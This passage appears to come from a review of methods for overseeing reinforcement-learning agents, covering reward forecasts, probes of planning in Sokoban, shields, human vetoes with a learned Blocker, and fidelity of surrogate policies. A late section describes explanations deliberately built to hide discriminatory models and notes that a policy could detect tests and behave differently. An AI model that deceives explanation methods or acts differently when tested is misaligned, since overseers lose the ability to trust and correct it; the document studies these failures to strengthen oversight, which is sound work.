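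### Forecasting rewards and events step by step

A single value hides information even when there is no tie. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, describe a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, going up is worth 3.26 and going down 3.52. These numbers do not show that one route pays everything at the end and the other pays a little at every step. Towers and colleagues therefore change the network to predict each of the next rewards separately:

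- up: 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26
- down: 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81

The network chooses the action with the largest sum, so the forecast is part of the policy, not a separate explanation. Towers and colleagues retrained existing Atari networks in this way without lowering their scores. In Breakout, for example, the retrained network scored 399 and the original scored 387. But the retrained network is a new policy, so its forecasts do not describe the original.

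In Space Invaders, the forecast for the next 40 steps had sharp peaks at steps 6 and 15, where the network predicted hitting an alien with high confidence, and flatter peaks later. The forecast shows when to expect points, but not where the player's ship will be or which alien it will hit.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that forecasts an outcome chosen by the user. For a given action in the present state, the method estimates the average value of that outcome at each later step, up to a limit. For example, if the outcome counts as 1 when a cart leaves its track and 0 otherwise, each estimate is the probability that the cart leaves the track at that step. The method learns these estimates from recorded experience and needs no simulator. It can also make them for an action the policy would not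 choose, so an overseer can compare that action with the policy's choice.

Ruggeri and colleagues object to previews that show only the most likely future. If the most likely result at each step has a 90 percent chance, the most likely ten-step path has only about a 35 percent chance. They also point out that small errors in a learned simulator accumulate over a long simulation.

Forecasts that give a separate probability for each event don't show how the events are connected. For example, a 30 percent chance of an alarm at step 3 and a 30 percent chance of a shutdown at step 4 could mean that the alarm always leads to the shutdown or that it never does. A local policy tree keeps this information for actions, because each branch is a complete sequence of actions.

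### Choosing examples to show

An overseer can also learn what to expect before the system starts work by watching examples of its behaviour. A policy can produce thousands of episodes, so someone has to choose which to show. *From Actions to Words* (2025) describes a standard method called HIGHLIGHTS, which scores each state by the gap between its highest and lowest Q-values, $I(s)$. This score is almost the same as the weight VIPER uses, and it also picks out critical states. HIGHLIGHTS shows the highest-scoring states and the moments around them. A variant compares each new state with the most similar one already chosen, to avoid showing the same situation repeatedly.

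Episodes with high stakes are not always good examples. In *Know your Trajectory*, Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025) ranked whole episodes of a spacecraft-landing task, collected throughout training. When they ranked by the average of $I(s)$, the top five episodes all ran to the 1,000-step time limit, with an average reward of 117. When they multiplied $I(s)$ by a measure of how close the craft was to its goal, the top five had an average reward of 207 and took 319 steps. They then replayed the best episode, forcing a different action at one step at a time and letting the policy continue, and found that every alternative received less reward.

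This ranking finds examples of success, as Clifford and colleagues intended. An overseer may learn more from failures, since five clean landings don't show when the craft will hover until time runs out. Clifford and colleagues also acknowledge that the ranking offers less insight into a fully trained policy, whose episodes are nearly all alike.

Altmann, Davignon and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, search for unusual behaviour instead. Their program varies the starting state, runs the policy and keeps the starting states that lead to the most distinctive episodes. Episodes score higher if they take routes far from those already found, or if they differ in how much ground they cover or how confident the policy is. This can expose behaviour that would never appear from the usual starting point. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent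 Behavior to a Human Terminator* (2025) proposes choosing the few episodes from which a learning program can best reconstruct the policy's Q-values. Both methods select episodes by formula rather than human judgement, and a person may not learn much from episodes that are informative for a program.

### Reading a plan from a network's internal activity

Some networks may form a plan before they act, in which case an overseer could read the plan directly. The best evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

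In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned Sokoban by trial and error, without a built-in model of the game. They trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that detect particular information in a network's activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether the player would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Another predicted whether the player would step onto it, and from where. Together, the predictions formed connected arrows from boxes to targets, although some plans had gaps. When they made the player stand still for the first five steps, the predictions became more accurate, as one would expect if the network was still working out its plan.

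A probe can find information that the network does not use. To test whether the network used what the probe found, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, then altered the network's activity so that it represented the long route as the plan. The player took the long route in 90 to 99 percent of attempts, depending on which layer they altered. Random changes of similar size worked about 30 percent of the time. Redirecting a box worked less often, in 56 to 81 percent of attempts.

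In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used probes to predict box movements on more difficult levels up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 percent accuracy. They left out the first five steps of each episode because the plan was still forming. Changing a box's planned direction changed what the player did in 49 percent of cases. Some directions would have made the puzzle unsolvable, so they also tried all three alternatives and counted a success in any of them, which raised the rate to 82.5 percent. Changing the player's own planned direction worked only 7 percent of the time, even though a probe predicted that direction fairly well. Accurate prediction therefore does not show that a probe has found what controls the behaviour.

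The network also revises its plans. In one level, it planned to move the last box along one route but later used another. It sometimes walks in circles before pushing a box, and its plan changes 60 percent faster during these cycles than at other times. An overseer who reads the plan too early may therefore approve one the network later abandons.

An overseer may be able to read the plan without probes. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that 59 of the network's 96 internal channels represent planned movements. For example, a high value at a square in the "right" channel for boxes means that a box there will go right. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of solved levels by 58 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37. They found similar channels in four other separately trained networks.

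Sokoban is an unusually favourable case because each layer of the network has the same grid layout as the board, so a plan appears as directions on squares. Other networks may not have such a layout, and Bush and colleagues leave open whether general-purpose agents learn to plan in more general environments.

### Internal plans or simulation

*Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) compared reading a system's internal activity with simulating its future, again in Sokoban. The researchers trained a separate network to predict the next five actions and counted a prediction as correct only if all five were right. For MuZero, which explicitly searches through possible futures before it acts, accuracy was 40 percent from the current state and action alone and 87 percent with access to the plan. If errors were equally common further ahead,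 the higher figure would fall to about 57 percent over 20 actions.

For two systems that do not search explicitly, internal activity improved the forecasts only moderately. Running their policies in a learned simulator worked better than reading MuZero's plans, because the simulator was almost perfect. Chung and colleagues then made accurate simulation harder by shrinking the simulator, making some moves fail at random or hiding the player's exact position. Accuracy generally fell less for action forecasts based on explicit plans. A policy in a bad simulation encounters states that were absent from its training and may behave differently than it would in reality.

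They also tested whether the player would step on a randomly chosen blue square within five steps. The square had no effect on the reward. For the two systems without explicit search, internal activity did not improve these forecasts, probably because tracking the square would not have increased the reward. An overseer might have the same difficulty with any harm that doesn't affect the reward, since a network's activity may contain no trace of it. A simulator that reproduces the whole scene can still show such an event, and these forecasts were excellent in the tests with an accurate simulator.

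Researchers have begun to apply trained predictors to language models too. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) trains an external model to forecast a reasoning model's behavior on new inputs, given a single record of its reasoning. The predictor learns patterns in such records instead of relying on their literal meaning.

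## Overseeing a system without reading its policy

Readable policies, surrogates and plan previews all help an overseer predict what a system will do next. Some people doubt that overseers need this help. They argue that nobody can foresee every action of a system that makes better choices than they do, but that tests, limits and supervision can still keep it safe, as they do for many tools that people use without understanding them.

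### Predictable results from unpredictable moves

Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played far better than its programmers. If they could have predicted each of its moves, they could have played just as well themselves. But they knew it would try to win, and they could be fairly confident that it would beat most opponents. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes how we become less sure of a system's actions but surer of their results as it becomes more capable than we are.

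The entry separates the two kinds of prediction with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. A spectator gives each of Deep Blue's possible moves a probability, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. The spectator's forecast of the next move is then the same for both programs, but the spectator should bet on Deep Blue and against RandomBlue. A surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder, while one from Deep Blue probably means that the spectator has missed something.

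An overseer who blocks every action that looks wrong may block some of the best ones. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. Most professionals would not have considered move 37 of the second game, which was AlphaGo's 19th. Later in that game, commentators took another of its moves for a blatant mistake. But AlphaGo maximised its probability of winning rather than its lead, so it would choose a 99 percent chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80 percent chance of winning by 20 points.

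Predicting a result this way requires some knowledge of the system. In the essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict any of the turns. To do so, he has to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, knows the city and plans well enough to get him there.

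A trained policy's aim is often uncertain. The Pong agents that Delfosse and colleagues studied won their games while largely ignoring the ball, so anyone who inferred from their wins that they had learned to follow it would have been wrong. Even an overseer who knows the aim can predict little about side effects from it. A friend driving to the airport may arrive on time but scrape a parked car on the way. Chess avoids this second problem because a legal move affects only the board.

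The argument also applies only to people who predict by their own reasoning. Someone with an exact copy of Deep Blue could learn its next move by running the copy, which is how a plan preview works. But they might still be unable to tell whether the move was good, which is the difficulty Bainbridge raised about human monitors.

### Trusting tools that nobody can explain

Medicine offers a different defence of unreadable systems. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium to stabilise mood although its mechanism remains uncertain. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible because they believed this made the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that it did not.

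Some bioethicists conclude that where people understand causes poorly, tested accuracy is a better reason to trust a system than an explanation is. Choosing a less accurate model because people can read it would then harm patients. On this view, regulators should still approve a system for a particular task, as they approve a drug for a particular condition, after a trial that compares it with existing care. Hospitals should then keep checking its accuracy.

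The same reasoning leads to a different interpretation of the model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as lower-risk. The model correctly predicted who would die under the usual care. The mistake would have been to use it to decide who needed care most urgently, because nobody had tested it for that decision.

Defenders of explanations can appeal to the same standard. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, in the *Hastings Center Report*, argues that even approximate explanations can make teams of clinicians and AI systems more accurate. If so, trials would show a benefit from giving doctors the explanations. In a 2025 review of the medical debate, Blackman finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI that lacks an explanation. Many of the policies that concern an overseer do act autonomously, with no doctor deciding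 whether to act on the output.

Tests can also miss rare situations. If a system fails in a share $p$ of episodes, the chance that $n$ independent test episodes show no failure is $(1-p)^n$. This drops below 5 percent when

$$n \gtrsim \frac{3}{p}$$

To be 95 percent confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 episodes, testers therefore need about 30,000 episodes without a failure. Even then, the system might fail almost 100 times in a million episodes of use. A simulator can easily run 30,000 episodes, but the result is only useful if those episodes resemble the situations the system will face. A drug trial has the same limitation, but a policy, unlike a drug, can take actions that lead it into situations the testers never saw.

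The tests must also measure the harm itself. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that had to cross a slippery grid without falling into lava. It learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training.

### Blocking actions that break a rule

Engineers can also limit what a system does without trusting its policy. A *shield* is a program that checks each action a policy proposes and replaces any that could lead to a breach of a formal rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the idea with a 100-litre water tank. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear.

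The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. At 94 litres, the open valve could add 6 litres before the system may close it again, which would fill the tank. Software finds such limits by treating the task as a game in which the environment may respond in the worst possible way. It calculates the *winning region*, the set of states from which the system can keep to the rule whatever the environment does. The shield allows an action only if every possible result lies in this region.

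A shield answers part of the argument for anticipation, because nobody has to notice the harm building up or predict the policy. Its designers need to know how the environment can respond, but the guarantee holds whatever actions the policy proposes. In Seaquest, Alshiekh and colleagues put a shield around a neural network without looking inside it. The shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, and the agent's performance did not change.

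The main drawback, as Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge, is that someone must supply at least an approximate model of when each action is unsafe. Researchers have since reduced how much designers need to know about the environment:

- *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a shield that learns the relevant probabilities from data and guarantees safety with high confidence.
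- *RECREG* (2026) describes a method that learns a backup policy to replace risky actions.
- *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a way to detect when the environment violates the shield's assumptions, and then to repair the specification and rebuild the shield.

But all these methods start from a description of what must not happen. The water-tank rule does not mention temperature, so a controller that also ran the heater could boil the water without breaking it. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) argues that people cannot hold in mind all the possible strategies of a much more capable agent, which is a general reason to expect such gaps. In his example, a novice cannot imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and knock the board over. Rules can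 work well in cases like this, because adequate rules are easier to write for a system that can affect only a few things.

### When a rule allows some risk

In many tasks no policy can avoid all risk, so engineers limit the probability of harm instead. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that this makes shielding much harder. In one of its examples, the system faces a 10 percent risk of harm even if it always acts as safely as possible. At each of two steps, it may also take a risky action that has a 10 percent chance of causing the harm immediately. Taking one risky action raises the total risk to 19 percent, and taking both raises it to 27.1 percent. If the limit is 20 percent, a shield that checks each action separately may allow both, which would push the total risk over the limit.

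A shield that keeps a record of past actions can block the second risky action. But even a complete record sometimes does not show whether a policy stays within a limit on the probability of harm. Suppose the limit is 50 percent, and chance sends a system into one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room offers a safe action and a harmful one. A policy that chooses the harmful action in only one room stays within the limit, but a policy that chooses it in both always causes harm. When the system proposes the harmful action in the left room, the record does not show what the system would have done in the right one.

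Heck and colleagues prove that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a task in which no shield that lacks knowledge of the policy can both enforce the limit and leave unchanged every policy already within it. Someone who could read the policy, or run it in the other room, could tell immediately whether it was within the limit. Heck and colleagues also built shields that start out strict and safely allow more as they record the system's behaviour, though these can need very many records.

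### Letting a person veto single actions

A human overseer can block a harmful action without a formal rule, as long as they recognise the harm in time. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested this on agents learning three Atari games. For about four and a half hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game and replaced any catastrophic action with a safe one. The agent also received a penalty for proposing the catastrophic action. The researchers then trained a neural network, the *Blocker*, to imitate the person's decisions, and it supervised the agent for another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

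| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | Deaths fell from 5 to 0.1 per 1,000 frames |

Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Penalties alone reduced the number but never stopped them. In Pong, they continued because the agent kept forgetting what it had learned. Even after mastering the game, it sometimes gave a catastrophic action a probability of 0.3. The Blocker therefore had to stay in place permanently.

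An early Blocker for Road Runner also shows how a supervisor that has tested well can fail in a rare situation. Deaths were rare at first, but after 16 million frames the agent began dying in a part of the screen that looked unlike the Blocker's training examples. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels, and the retrained Blocker cut the average death rate by a factor of 20.

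Human labour is the other obstacle. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person must spend as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time needed to judge one observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations per catastrophe, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs to learn from. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives about four and a half hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid most catastrophes, $\rho$ rose to around 100,000. Starting with such an agent would have taken about 110 days of constant watching. The better an agent already behaves, the longer a person must wait for examples of what to block.

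Saunders and colleagues chose only catastrophes that the overseer could prevent at the last moment. Losing a point in Pong would have been a harder test, because the decisive mistake can come hundreds of frames before the ball passes the paddle. The overseer would have to recognise that a harmless-looking move would lead to the loss, and a veto was supposed to make such foresight unnecessary. A shield can prevent harms that take longer to develop, but only those its rule covers. Both methods can therefore fail to prevent harm that develops slowly and that the designers did not foresee.

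More recent work reduces the burden on the person. *UniIntervene++* (2026) notes that most such systems for training robots still rely on an operator to monitor the robot, choose when to step in and supply the correction. In its method, a second learning agent decides when to step in and what correction to make, and human takeover remains as a fallback.

### Directing the overseer's attention

Software can show an overseer where to look instead of acting for them. In *Intelligent support for Human Oversight*, Klößner, Belo and colleagues (2026) consider a person monitoring four delivery drones on a screen with 32 readings, such as battery level and wind speed. Highlighting every possible problem would overwhelm the person or teach them to ignore the alerts. The researchers therefore trained a policy to choose what to highlight, based on an estimate of what the person already knows.

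They trained the alert policy on a simulated user. At each step, a model of human gaze selects which reading the user looks at, and it is more likely to select highlighted readings. The user then knows that reading's current value, while their beliefs about the others become out of date. The policy loses points for every false belief, weighted by importance, and for every highlight. The penalty is 100 points for each step in which the user believes a failed rotor is working, and 500 points for each step in which a reading is highlighted. A highlight that the user sees at once is therefore worthwhile only if the user would otherwise have remained unaware of the failure for more than five steps.

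The results are preliminary, and Klößner and colleagues have not yet tested the policy with real users. It often highlighted critical events, such as a rotor failure, but missed some where an alert would probably have helped. It estimates only what the user knows about the present. Good alerts could help a person notice a problem sooner, but no sooner than it appears in the readings. The overseer also depends on a second trained policy, which may have failures of its own.

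### When a forecast of the outcome is enough

If tests, shields and vetoes leave gaps, an overseer may be able to fill some without predicting every move. The passenger on the way to the airport does not need to know each turn, but may want to know whether the car will cross a toll bridge or arrive by five o'clock. The method of Ruggeri and colleagues already gives such forecasts by estimating the probability of a chosen event at each later step. An overseer could use such a forecast even if the system chose its actions far better than any person could.

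Forecasting outcomes works best for events that people can name and judge, and is less useful when the system's intermediate goals are as hard to assess as its moves. Halfway through AlphaGo's second game against Lee, the program's estimated chance of winning was already high, but professional commentators could not tell who was ahead. Even an accurate forecast of that position would not have been enough for them to decide whether to object to the moves leading to it. Outcome forecasts, like shields, also don't cover harms that nobody thought to ask about.

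Both sides could accept the same kind of experiment as evidence. All overseers would have a tested system, a shield and alerts, and some would also have a readable policy or a forecast. People who think anticipation is necessary should change their minds if overseers without this extra information prevent just as much harm, provided that the trial includes rare situations and slow-building harms outside the shield's rules. People who put tested accuracy first already ask for trials that measure real outcomes, and they should change their minds if the extra information prevents enough harm to outweigh any loss of performance. Langer and colleagues' proposal to have people monitor a system for a set period would suit this comparison. Saunders and colleagues compared blocking with only two alternatives, penalties and no oversight, so their results cannot show whether a forecast would have helped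 the overseer.

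## Whether the copy shows what the original policy will do

A surrogate policy helps an overseer only if it shows how the original policy behaves. A mistake in the surrogate does no direct damage while the original still chooses the actions, but it gives the overseer a false expectation, so they may approve a harmful action or stop a harmless one. Researchers usually evaluate surrogates by fidelity or return, but a surrogate can score well on either measure and still mislead the overseer.

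### Fidelity and return can disagree

Qian and colleagues fitted surrogates to networks that land a simulated spacecraft by firing one of three engines or doing nothing. One network had learned by DQN, a common method that estimates Q-values. Among its surrogates, the one that matched more of its actions earned far less:

| Surrogate | States in which it agrees with the network | Return, as a share of the network's |
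|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 78.0% | 45.6% |
| Logistic regression (one weighted sum per action) | 73.0% | 198.4% |

A surrogate that chose the same action as the original in every state would earn the same return on average. A surrogate that earns 198.4 percent of the original's return must therefore behave differently from it, as must one that earns 45.6 percent. An overseer who studied the logistic formulas would expect better landings than the network makes, and could not learn from them which mistakes lower the network's return.

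Qian and colleagues treat return as the main measure and fidelity as a secondary one. That order suits an engineer who wants to replace the network, but not an overseer who wants to know what the network will do next.

Copies with nearly equal fidelity can also perform very differently. Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, copied agents that command eight soldiers against eight in the video game StarCraft II. A VIPER tree agreed with the original in 76.5 percent of states and won 0.7 percent of its games. A tree from DAgger, the imitation method that VIPER extends, agreed in 76.7 percent and won 22.8 percent. A support vector machine, a classifier that few people could follow by hand, agreed in 76.9 percent and won 78.8 percent. All three differed from the original in almost a quarter of states, and the fidelity score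 does not show which ones.

High fidelity may also be trivial. One of Qian and colleagues' Ms. Pac-Man networks chose the same action in all 173,506 recorded states, so a "tree" with a single leaf matched it perfectly. A fidelity score is easier to judge next to the score $b$ of a rule that always gives the original's most common action. The surrogate's improvement on that rule, as a share of the possible improvement, is

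$$\frac{\text{fidelity} - b}{1 - b}$$

If the original policy chooses the same action in 90 percent of states, a surrogate that always predicts that action has 90 percent fidelity. A surrogate with 95 percent fidelity achieves only half of the possible improvement over that baseline.

### How small errors add up

An overseer who sees each new state can look up the surrogate's action for it, so a wrong prediction at one step does not affect the next. In a forecast of several steps, however, one wrong action leads to a state the original policy may never reach, and all later predictions start from there.

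Suppose a surrogate agrees with the original in 98 percent of states. If its errors were independent, the chance of matching 50 actions in a row would be

$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

For the spacecraft tree, with 78 percent agreement, the chance of matching even five actions would be 29 percent.

Treating errors as independent is a simplification, because successive states resemble each other and a surrogate that is wrong in one is often wrong in the next. A surrogate with 98 percent agreement could match anywhere from 0 to 98 percent of 50-step episodes in full. It would match none if it made exactly one error in every episode, perhaps always at touchdown, and 98 percent if all its errors fell in 2 percent of episodes, where it was wrong at every step. Researchers have to compare whole sequences to learn how far ahead a surrogate can predict.

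Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026) show in *ORCAID* that average error is only loosely related to the result of an episode. They studied policies whose actions are quantities, such as how hard to push. Two such policies hardly ever choose exactly the same action, so they measured fidelity by the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the actions. Their method, ORCAID, divides the states into regions with slanted boundaries and fits linear formulas in each. They compared it with ordinary decision trees and two older rule-fitting methods, Cubist and RuleFit.

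| Task | Surrogate | Mean squared error | Return, as a share of the original's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a double pendulum | ORCAID | 0.012 | 103% |
| Balancing a double pendulum | Cubist | 0.012 | 69% |
| Hopping robot | ORCAID | 0.051 | 89% |
| Hopping robot | Decision tree | 0.056 | 17% |
| Hopping robot | RuleFit | 0.077 | 85% |

On the hopping robot, the decision tree had an error only about 10 percent larger than ORCAID's, but the tree earned less than a fifth of the original policy's return. RuleFit had the largest error of the three and still earned 85 percent of the original's return. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues attribute such results to *drift*, in which small deviations build up until the surrogate follows a different path. The 69 percent figure is uncertain, with a standard error of 14 points.

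Reducing a surrogate's average error can lower its return. For a single pendulum, a Cubist surrogate with one rule had an error of 0.017 and about the same return as the original policy. With two rules, the error fell to 0.012 and the return fell to 63 percent.

Return is only indirect evidence of drift, however, because a surrogate can also follow a different path and earn just as much.

### Equal success, different conduct

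In their student project, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) trained a network to balance a pole on a cart by pushing the cart with any force from −3 to 3, then copied the network into a decision tree at most seven levels deep. The tree kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 test episodes, matching the network's perfect score. But the network pushed smoothly and held the pole almost upright, while the tree switched rapidly between pushing left and right.

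The switching happens because each leaf of the tree gives one fixed force. Suppose the pole leans slightly and the network would push with a force of 0.05, but the nearest leaf gives 0.5. The tree pushes too hard, the pole tips the other way, and the next leaf pushes it back. The return doesn't show this because the reward counts only the steps for which the pole stays up.

An overseer who read the tree would expect jerky motion and, on a real machine, the mechanical wear that Al-Tamari and Kadour warn about, but the network would cause neither. The opposite mistake would be more serious, since an overseer who read a smooth surrogate could miss jerky control by the original. A test can catch such differences only if it compares the actions themselves or something else the overseer cares about, such as how often the force changes direction.

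### Errors in rare states

Suppose a surrogate is wrong in only one kind of state, which occurs once in every 1,000 steps, so its fidelity is 99.9 percent. If that state is an emergency in which a security system disconnects a server, the surrogate predicts the routine actions correctly but gets the action the overseer most needed to decide on wrong. A test may also miss the error, because a random sample of 500 states has a 61 percent chance of containing no such emergency, and the measured fidelity would then be 100 percent.

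A fidelity score that counts every state equally hides how much each one matters, as in the corridor where a surrogate lost the whole reward by missing a single door. The score also depends on how varied the test is. In *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*, Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021) fitted decision trees to agents playing 13 Atari games. In one version, they made play more varied by repeating the previous action a quarter of the time, whatever the agent chose. The trees matched the agents less often in 12 of the 13 games, even though new trees had been fitted to the varied play. In Seaquest, agreement fell from 93.2 to 66.2 percent.

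Sieusahai and Guzdial also tested the trees on new episodes, but in ordinary play this was an easy test. The set-up differed from training only in that the player stood still for 25 to 29 moves at the start instead of 0 to 24. The trees agreed with the agents in at least 90 percent of states in 11 of the 13 games. Varied play was a harder test. In Space Invaders, agreement on new episodes was 99.5 percent in ordinary play and 65.3 percent in varied play.

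### Readable rules about unreadable features

Qian and colleagues' Atari trees, which test numbered network outputs, show that a rule may be easy to follow but useless for predicting an action from the screen. In an earlier version of this work, *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, one Ms. Pac-Man tree begins by testing whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283. Nobody can tell this by watching the game, so the reader has to run part of the network that the tree is meant to explain. Even then, the reader cannot say what change on the screen would lead to a different action.

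Putting the rule into words does not solve the problem. Qian and colleagues used a language model to write explanations of their surrogates. According to one, the agent took action 7 because feature 13 was above its threshold and features 7 and 11 were below theirs. This describes the tree accurately, but it does not refer to anything on the screen.

Sieusahai and Guzdial avoided this problem by turning the screen into objects before fitting a tree. Their program treats the most common colour as background, groups adjacent pixels of the same colour into objects, and records each object's position and velocity. In Breakout, the ball and the paddle have the same colour, so the program treats them as a single new object whenever they touch. The method also worked less well in Boxing, where the moving arms keep changing the shapes on the screen.

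Even when a surrogate's inputs are readable, the original policy may rely on different ones. To test this, Sieusahai and Guzdial changed the objects that mattered most to a surrogate's prediction, then checked whether the agent's action changed too. The action changed in 72 percent of cases on average, ranging from 41 percent in Asterix to 95 percent in Ms. Pac-Man. This suggests that the surrogate and the agent often relied on the same objects. But the researchers did not make equally large changes to less important objects, so some actions might have changed whichever objects were changed. The surrogate was also a group of 100 trees, which is much harder to read than a single tree.

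### Explanations built to mislead

The faults described so far are accidental, but people can also design explanations to hide what a model does. Two research teams demonstrated this in 2020, both with classifiers rather than policies.

Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani studied a model for bail decisions that relied on race and gender. They wrote readable rules that replaced these two features with correlated ones. The rules still agreed with the model in most cases, and they led people with legal training to trust a model they would otherwise have rejected.

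Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that LIME and a related method, SHAP, can give misleading explanations. Both methods test a model on altered inputs that often look unlike real data, so Slack and colleagues built a classifier that could recognise those inputs. It discriminated by race in real cases but gave harmless answers to the altered inputs, and the explanations described mostly the harmless behaviour.

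Lakkaraju and Bastani's trick can work whenever inputs nearly always change together, as some of a policy's inputs do. In Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle moves with the ball, so a decision tree that relies on the ball could match a network that relies on the paddle in almost every ordinary state, even if no one meant to mislead. A fidelity test would expose the difference only if it included enough states where the paddle wasn't following the ball.

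Slack and colleagues' trick could work on a policy if the explanation method queried it in states that never occur in normal use. Fitting the surrogate to recordings of normal operation prevents this. But using recordings would not help if the policy could detect a test and behave differently during it, because the recordings would show the wrong behaviour.

### What better training and reporting can repair

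Liu and colleagues train surrogates for agreement directly. They lower a surrogate's score when it differs from the original:

$$\text{score} = U - \eta\left[\pi(a \mid s) - \hat{\pi}(a \mid s)\right]^2$$

Here $U$ is the return, the bracket compares the probabilities the two policies assign to an action, and $\eta$ sets the weight given to agreement. The program approximates this score and keeps a new surrogate only if it does better than the previous one.

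On a StarCraft map with three soldiers on each side, this method produced trees with 89.3 percent agreement, compared with 66.0 percent for VIPER. Its trees won 87.7 percent of games, compared with 77.8 percent for VIPER's. On the map with eight soldiers per side, its trees reached only 79.1 percent agreement, compared with 76.5 percent for VIPER, and won 24 percent of games. Training for agreement therefore reduces ordinary mismatches only as far as the tree's form can represent the original's behaviour. Rare states also still have little influence on the average.

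VIPER's weights give more influence to rare states where a mistake loses a lot of reward. They do not help with a rare action that harms someone without lowering the reward. The weighting may also reduce agreement elsewhere. On the three-soldier map, VIPER agreed with the original policy less often than the unweighted DAgger tree (66.0 against 71.7 percent) and won about as many games. Liu and colleagues argue that VIPER discards many useful examples and therefore does poorly in rare states.

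Reducing drift requires training the surrogate on examples from outside the original's usual path. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues add random noise to recorded states and note the original's action in each. They then apply DAgger, but keep only the states where the surrogate's action differs sharply from the original's. For a swimming robot, surrogates of the same depth achieved 90 percent of the original's return with DAgger and 72 percent without it. In a simpler pendulum task, DAgger made no difference to the return.

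A local surrogate, fitted only to states near the current one, can describe an emergency that a global surrogate would miss. It also covers fewer steps, so errors have less time to build up. But it gives no warning of emergencies that start from other states, and its inputs may still be unreadable. If its size is limited, it may leave out unlikely actions, as local policy trees do. Slack and colleagues' attack targeted local explanations, so fitting a surrogate locally does not protect against deliberate deception.

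Some disagreement between the surrogate and the original policy will remain, so engineers can also show the overseer where it occurs. Software can run both policies in each state and flag states where their actions differ, so the overseer knows the surrogate's rule does not explain the original's action. This works for the current state, but finding later disagreements requires simulating the original. Flags also do not make unreadable features clearer.

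Qian and colleagues' tree diagrams contain some of this information. Each leaf shows how many training states reached it and how often the original policy chose the leaf's action. One Ms. Pac-Man leaf covers 76,141 states, and the original policy chose action 7 in 99.7 percent of them. A reader has good reason to rely on that leaf in similar states, but much less reason to rely on a leaf with 60 percent agreement or only a handful of states.

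### If the surrogate takes over

Some of these failures disappear if engineers let the surrogate choose the actions. Others become faults in the running system:

| Problem when the original acts | What happens if the surrogate acts instead |
|---|---|
| The surrogate chooses different actions | The disagreement no longer matters in itself, but the surrogate must perform well |
| Its forecasts drift from the original's path | The forecasts now use the right policy, but accumulated mistakes can still lower the return |
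| It suggests jerky motion where the original moves smoothly | The motion really is jerky |
| It gives the wrong action in a rare emergency | The system takes the wrong action |
| Its rules use unreadable features | The features are still unreadable |
| Its rules conceal what the original relies on | The rules now show what drives the actions, though an innocent-looking input may still stand in for another |

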